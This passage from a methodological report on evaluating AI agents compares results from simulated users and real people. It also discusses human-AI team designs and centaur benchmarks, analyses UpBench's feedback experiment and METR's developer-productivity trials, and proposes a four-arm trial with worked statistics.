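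Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They set each task's difficulty from five runs with the simulated customer, and an agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Some of the "impossible" tasks would therefore have gone better in a second round of simulation too. Rerunning the simulation on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap is real.

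This can't explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew on the same pool of tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Testing with a single simulated customer gives only one success rate, so it can't show this difference.

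Simulation can also give a misleading picture of who causes failures. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They judged the agent alone responsible for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24 percent of those with people. They judged the person alone responsible for 62 percent of the failures with people, often because the person misunderstood something or followed only some of the instructions. A good agent should still notice such misunderstandings, because real customers will have them too.

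### What a result with simulated people supports

Designers often check a simulated person by asking whether the conversation seems natural. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, has people rate how human, coherent and consistent with its goal the simulated user is. In a similar check by Shao and colleagues, annotators found the simulated person's behaviour plausible in 90 percent of sessions. When they tried to pick out the simulated session from a pair, they were right only 57 percent of the time. But the same agent delivered a travel plan in 73.5 percent of simulated sessions and in all of the real ones. The conditions differed, because the real users brought their own requests and made sure the work got finished, but the results show that a convincing conversation doesn't guarantee a realistic success rate.

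A high score with a simulated customer is good evidence that the agent can follow the policy, use the tools and get information from somebody cooperative. A failure can also be informative, once a reviewer has checked that the simulated customer didn't cause it. The score doesn't estimate how often the agent will succeed with real people, and simulated users' ratings of the agent are even less reliable. When GPT-5.1 played the user, its ratings of how human the agent seemed were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale.

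Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons between agents, then running a smaller test with people. This is sensible, but neither of the two studies establishes that simulation ranks agents correctly, because each had people talk to only one agent. Until a study has people talk to several agents, designers should at least run every agent with two or three different models playing the customer. Changing the customer model can move a score by 9 points, so a 5-point lead that appears with only one customer model is weak evidence that an agent is better.

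The test with people needs enough tasks to detect a lead of the size in question. If agent A beats agent B by 10 points with real customers on 50 tasks, and their results differ on 15 of those tasks, the standard error of the lead is 7.6 points, so A might be no better than B. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 3.8 points. Fifty conversations per agent can be enough to show that a large lead in simulation disappears with real people, but confirming a narrow lead takes several hundred.

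## Testing collaboration with real people

A test with real customers can show which of two agents people work with more successfully, but not whether those people needed an agent at all. To find that out, a designer has to compare the team with each member working alone. Collaborative Gym's test with real users, for example, had no condition in which people worked alone.

### Two questions about a team

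The comparison can answer two different questions:

- Does the team do better than the person alone?
- Does the team do better than the person alone and the agent alone, whichever of those is better?

Suppose a junior analyst at the coffee wholesaler gets 50 of 100 reports right alone, an agent gets 80 right alone, and the analyst gets 70 right with the agent's help. With help, the analyst gets 20 more reports right, but the wholesaler would have had 10 more correct reports if the analyst had left the agent's work unchanged.

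This can happen even when the analyst catches real mistakes. Suppose the analyst reviews all 100 of the agent's reports and repairs 8 of the 20 wrong ones, but spoils 18 of the 80 right ones, perhaps by putting cancelled orders back into the total. If the agent's success rate is a, and the reviewer repairs a share r of its failures and spoils a share s of its successes, the team's success rate is

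T = a + (1 − a)·r − a·s.

Review helps only if (1 − a)·r is larger than a·s, where a is the agent's success rate, r is the share of failures the reviewer repairs, and s is the share of successes the reviewer spoils. If the agent is right 80 percent of the time, an analyst who repairs 40 percent of the failures can spoil up to 10 percent of the successes before review does more harm than good. If the agent is right 95 percent of the time, the limit falls to about 2 percent, so a reviewer who improves an average agent's work can damage that of a very good one.

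If the bank insists that an employee prepare the report, the wholesaler only needs to know whether the agent helps that employee. If the wholesaler could hand the whole job to an agent, it needs the answer to the second question, which Li and Nakahara express in terms of loss.

Even the second test can be too easy to pass. Suppose half the work is tables and half is commentary. The agent gets 90 percent of the tables and 40 percent of the commentaries right, and the analyst's scores are the reverse. Each averages 65 percent, so a team that averages 80 percent passes both tests. But the wholesaler could reach 90 percent by giving all the tables to the agent and all the commentary to the analyst. Designers can check for this by comparing results separately for each kind of work.

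### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Benchmarks direct research, so testing AI alone encourages developers to replace people, while testing teams would encourage them to build systems that help people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson add that centaur evaluations can directly measure helpfulness and interpretability (how well a person can understand what the system did), and can be harder and more realistic than existing tests.

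The argument about incentives depends on the claim that agents that work well alone don't necessarily help people well. ChatBench supports this claim, at least for short questions, because it found a weak correlation between a model's accuracy on its own and how much it helps people.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, sets out what a centaur evaluation has to specify: who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can see and do, and how the scoring works. It summarises the results for model i as

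Y = fᵢ(K, L),

where Y is performance, K is the computing budget in tokens and L is minutes of human time. The person alone is then fᵢ(0, L), the agent alone is fᵢ(K, 0) and the team is fᵢ(K, L).

Because the formula includes L, the designer has to decide how long people get. Suppose a team scores 80 using 30 minutes of the sales manager's time, while the manager alone would score 30 after 30 minutes and 90 after two hours. The team wins by 50 points if the manager working alone also gets 30 minutes, but loses by 10 if the manager gets two hours. The formula also gives the value of extra human time. If the agent scores 60 with no help, 75 with ten minutes of help and 80 with thirty, the first ten minutes add 1.5 points per minute and the next twenty add 0.25 points per minute.

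### Scores that depend on who takes part

An objection to centaur evaluations is that a model's score depends on the people who used it. Part of this problem is statistical. If people's success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and ten different people work with each model, the standard error of the difference between two models is

√(15²/10 + 15²/10) = 6.7 points.

If different people work with each model, a 10-point lead could come from one group having more capable participants. Larger groups reduce the effect of such differences, and so does having each person work with both models on different tasks.

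The same assistant may also help one kind of person much more than another, and adding participants doesn't solve that problem. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 573 consultants on data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT and some training in using it outscored the control group on three tasks, but they did not match expert data scientists. ChatGPT might have added far less to the experts' scores. A centaur score therefore applies only to people like those in the test, and the designer should describe the participants as carefully as the tasks.

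*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving people out. An assistant model writes guidance for a standard, weaker "worker" model, which then does the task. In a second condition, the assistant does the task itself. A panel of language model judges compares the results without being told which model produced them. The benchmark has seven tasks, each with ten runs.

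On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best assistant. On three tasks, the worker did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models, and only one model's guidance helped on average. Luck in recruiting can't explain these results, because every test uses the same worker model. But with only one worker, the benchmark can't measure how much scores vary with who takes part. The worker model may also follow bad advice that a person would ignore. Repeating the test with worker models of different abilities would be a cheap first step towards measuring the variation.

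*CentaurEval* (2025) tested 45 people on programming tasks. People with AI solved 31.11 percent of the tasks, compared with 18.89 percent for people alone and 0.67 percent for models alone. However, the designers required every task to include something that the best coding agents could not do and to be inefficient to do entirely by hand, so the tasks favour teams. The result shows that people can benefit from working with AI on such tasks, but not how common these tasks are in ordinary work.

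### UpBench's experiment with feedback

UpBench gives the person a narrower role. Expert freelancers marked each agent's work against the job's rubric and commented on each criterion. If the work failed, the agent could try again with its old submission and the comments, and an expert marked the revision.

Suppose the agent attempts N jobs and passes P of them the first time. It retries M of the failed jobs with feedback and passes B of those. Yi and colleagues then calculate

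absolute lift = B / N,

relative lift = B / P,

rescue rate = B / M.

The job counts in this table follow from the published rates and the 322 jobs:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at the first attempt | 39.8% (128 jobs) | 19.9% (64) | 19.6% (63) |
| Failed jobs retried with feedback | About 159 | About 222 | About 237 |
| Retried jobs completed | 37 | 40 | 45 |
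| Completed overall | 51.2% | 32.3% | 33.5% |
| Absolute lift | 11.5 points | 12.4 points | 14.0 points |
| Relative lift | 28.9% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Rescue rate | 23.3% | 18.0% | 19.0% |

How large the improvement looks depends on the measure. VentureBeat reported that completion rates "surge by up to 70%", which is close to GPT-5's relative lift. GPT-5's completion rate rose by 14 percentage points, and the relative lift is large mainly because the rate started so low. Claude had the smallest relative lift, although it completed the largest share of the jobs it retried. Results for single categories also need care. Claude's completion rate in data science rose from 64 to 93 percent, but this was a rise from 9 to 13 of only 14 jobs.

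The experiment also could not have shown that feedback does harm. Agents retried only failed jobs, and a job that passed the first time kept its pass, so the lift can never fall below zero. This design sets s in the earlier formula, the share of good work that gets spoiled, to zero. A client who doesn't know whether a draft would pass may comment on a good one, and the agent may then spoil it while revising.

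### How much of the gain came from the feedback

Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no unaided retry on the failed jobs. If Claude had succeeded without help on 10 percent of the 159 jobs it retried, that would account for about 16 of the 37 rescued jobs. The other 21 are 6.5 percent of all jobs, so feedback would have added 6.5 percentage points instead of 11.5.

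Ten percent is only an illustration, and the true figure could be higher. If every job were equally hard and attempts were independent, an unaided second attempt would succeed as often as the first, which is 39.8 percent of the time for Claude, 19.9 percent for Gemini and 19.6 percent for GPT-5. These rates are all higher than the rescue rates with feedback. An unaided retry would do worse than this because the jobs an agent has failed are harder than average, but nobody knows how much worse. The feedback may therefore have contributed most of the gain or very little of it.

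Inconsistent grading could also explain some of the rescues. If regrading the same failed work turned 5 percent of failures into passes, about 8 of Claude's 37 rescued jobs would have passed without any improvement.

In the published procedure, the agent receives the job and the rubric on the first attempt, and both again with the comments on the second. The comments therefore told the agent which criteria it had missed and why, but didn't reveal any new criteria. Providing the rubric from the start makes the gain somewhat more convincing as evidence that agents can use feedback. It also makes the completion rates less realistic, because clients don't normally supply a checklist of acceptance criteria.

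Yi and colleagues use one symbol for the expert who comments on the work and the expert who regrades it after revision, but they do not say whether the same freelancer did both. If so, the agent only had to satisfy the person who had just told it what to change, and another expert might have been harder to please. Upwork could check, because the database records who did each evaluation.

Upwork, the researchers' employer, makes its money when people hire freelancers. Andrew Rabinovich, one of the researchers and Upwork's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that the results support the company's "firm belief" in people and AI working together. Upwork's commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but including the missing control could have shrunk the main finding, so it would be valuable for somebody else to repeat the experiment.

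This experiment leaves both questions about teams unanswered because it has no condition in which people do the jobs alone. Upwork could add one fairly easily, since the original freelancers delivered work for every job. It could mix that work in with the agents' submissions and have independent experts mark it against the same rubrics.

### When feedback is worth paying for

Yi and colleagues also offer a way to decide whether human feedback justifies its cost. If an approach succeeds with probability s, costs c and produces a result worth V, its expected net value is s·V − c. Two approaches are equally good when the job is worth

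V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L),

where H is the approach with the higher cost and success rate and L is the one with the lower. For a job worth more than V*, the buyer should choose the more expensive approach.

Suppose Claude costs $2 per job alone and $12 with feedback. With its success rates of 39.8 and 51.2 percent,

V* = (12 − 2) / (0.512 − 0.398) = $88.

Feedback would then be worth buying for a $150 job but not for a $50 one.

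This calculation compares feedback with giving up after one attempt, but the buyer could also ask the agent to try again. If 16 of the failed jobs succeeded on an unaided retry, the success rate would rise to 44.7 percent. Since the agent retries only about half the jobs, the average cost would rise by about $1, to $3. The break-even value for feedback would then be (12 − 3) / (0.512 − 0.447), or about $138.

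The $12 may also be too low. According to VentureBeat, experts spent an average of 20 minutes on each review. They have to review every first attempt to find the failures and then review the revisions, which takes about 30 minutes per job. At $40 an hour, that costs $20 and raises the break-even value compared with a single attempt to about $175. The UpBench jobs all cost less than $500, so differences like these could change the decision for many of them.

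Yi and colleagues suggest that agents working alone suit low-value jobs, feedback suits the middle range and people working alone suit the most valuable jobs, but the middle range doesn't always exist. If a person succeeds 95 percent of the time and charges $150, feedback at $12 is best for jobs worth $88 to $315. If the same person charges $40, the agent alone is best for jobs worth less than about $69 and the person alone is best above that. The formula also treats a failure as worth nothing, but a wrong sales total that reaches the bank could cost the wholesaler far more than the price of the job.

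### METR's trials with programmers

METR's first trial compares people working with AI to people working alone. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for a task only after it was listed, so nobody could make AI look better by splitting the task into smaller ones afterwards. The programmers recorded their time and, when AI was allowed, mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

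The researchers measured the change as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

AI increased the time the programmers took by 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. A designer who only asks participants whether an agent helped could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

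These tools are long out of date, and people who know a large codebase well may gain less from help than others. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new participants took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), and both intervals include zero change.

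METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

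A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if programmers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 5 percent less with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will show a saving of 5 percent. Across all ten, AI would cut the total time from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66 percent.

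The larger figure can also mislead, because the programmer might never have attempted the 20-hour tasks without AI. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of the benefit. Uplift on old tasks is the speedup on work people would have done without AI, which is 1.05 times in this example. Uplift on new tasks is the speedup on the work they choose to do once they have AI, which is 2.9 times here. Uplift in value compares what the work is worth with and without AI, and here depends on how useful the two extra tasks were.

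The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes leaving out important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and also large, open-ended tasks that were hard to describe neatly.

When people won't work without AI, a designer can compare teams that use different models. *Cyborg evals* proposes giving one group the current generation of models and the other the next. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a similar pilot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

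A fixed task stops participants from choosing work that favors one condition, but results from a single task are weak evidence about other work. This design also leaves both questions about teams unanswered. It shows which model is the better partner, but Fable 5 might have done just as well without help.

### Trials outside programming

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, the same pattern as the junior analyst's. Combining the two tended to improve performance when the person was the stronger partner and reduce it when the AI was. The combinations also tended to do worse when the task was to make a decision and better when it was to create something. *From Augmentation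 to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar contrast as "failure in judgment, success in creation".

The formula for review suggests why it matters which partner is stronger, since a person reviewing a strong AI's work has few errors to fix and a lot of correct work they could spoil. The experiments predate today's agents, so the averages are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how large the effect is now.

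Trials published in 2026 also had mixed results. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams assessed whether social science research could be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Jia, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in customer service on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Some workers supervised an agent that handled the chats suitable for AI, and these workers handled the rest themselves. Workers in the control group handled every chat. The agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how often customers had to try again, but customers' ratings of the chats suitable for AI fell substantially. Whether a worker with an agent did better than a worker alone therefore depends on whether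 the company cares more about time or satisfaction.

Workers who took over a chat preserved its quality when the agent had run into a technical problem, but were less effective when the customer was already frustrated. With frustrated customers, they sent fewer messages and did less to find out what was wrong. Workers also gave more attention to the chats that the agent couldn't handle, which improved those chats. A test of only the agent's work would miss this benefit.

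In other work, the person may add less judgment than it seems. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to study data with an agent and recommend a policy. A coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour for four choices of method and the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. They followed the agent on 86 percent of the choices of method, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. More than half later described the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

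Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But if people follow it just as readily when it is wrong, r and s in the formula will both be close to zero, and the team will score about the same as the agent alone. A designer can check for this by planting a few errors in the agent's drafts and counting how many of those errors people correct.

### A design with four arms

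For the coffee wholesaler's reports, a trial that answers both questions and isolates the effect of human help needs four conditions, or arms:

| Arm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Person alone | An analyst writes the report without AI |
| Agent alone | An agent writes the report and nobody intervenes |
| Unaided retry | The agent gets its draft back with a request to check and improve it |
| Team | An analyst and the agent improve a copy of the same draft |

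If the last two arms start from identical drafts, a lucky first attempt can't favour either. The agent should have the same model, tools and budget in both. All drafts, including the good ones, should go through both arms so that the trial can detect when a second attempt makes the work worse. The Remote Labor Index's automated critic improved agents' work, so a designer with enough money could add a fifth arm, in which the agent gets comments from another model, to test whether a person's comments help more.

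The designer chooses the tasks and randomly assigns each to be done with or without the agent, so participants can't hold back the ones they would hate to do by hand. Each analyst does some reports alone and others with the agent, but never the same report twice. Half the analysts start alone and the rest start with the agent. Every report counts in its assigned arm, even if the analyst gives up. Otherwise the person-alone arm would lose its hardest reports, as probably happened in METR's follow-up.

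The graders should be people who gave no feedback and don't know which arm produced a report. At least two should mark each report, with drafts and revisions in random order. The designer should also record all the time people spend on the task, including writing instructions, reading drafts and working on reports that fail. People often do something else while an agent runs, so logging their active time is more reliable than asking them afterwards.

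The results might look like this:

| Arm | Reports completed | Human minutes per report |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60% | 120 |
| Agent alone | 50% | 0 |
| Unaided retry | 62% | 0 |
| Team | 70% | 25 |

The team beats the analyst by 10 points and saves 95 minutes per report. It beats the agent's first attempt by 20 points, but the agent gains 12 of those by checking its own work. The wholesaler's best alternative to the team is therefore the agent with a retry, and the 25 minutes of human time add 8 points. To answer the second question, the designer should test the team against each of the other arms separately. Using only the highest of their measured scores as the standard would tend to set the standard too high, because the highest score is often partly luck.

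This trial needs more reports than most of the studies above had tasks. It needs about 350 reports in each of the two arms to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the 10-point lead over the analyst, which means 700 hours of people working alone. Detecting the 8-point lead over the unaided retry takes fewer, about 240 drafts, because both arms start from the same drafts. That figure assumes the two arms reach different results on a fifth of them. A designer who can't run the full trial could first run the agent and retry arms on all the reports, which needs no human work except grading, and then use the available human hours on a random subset.
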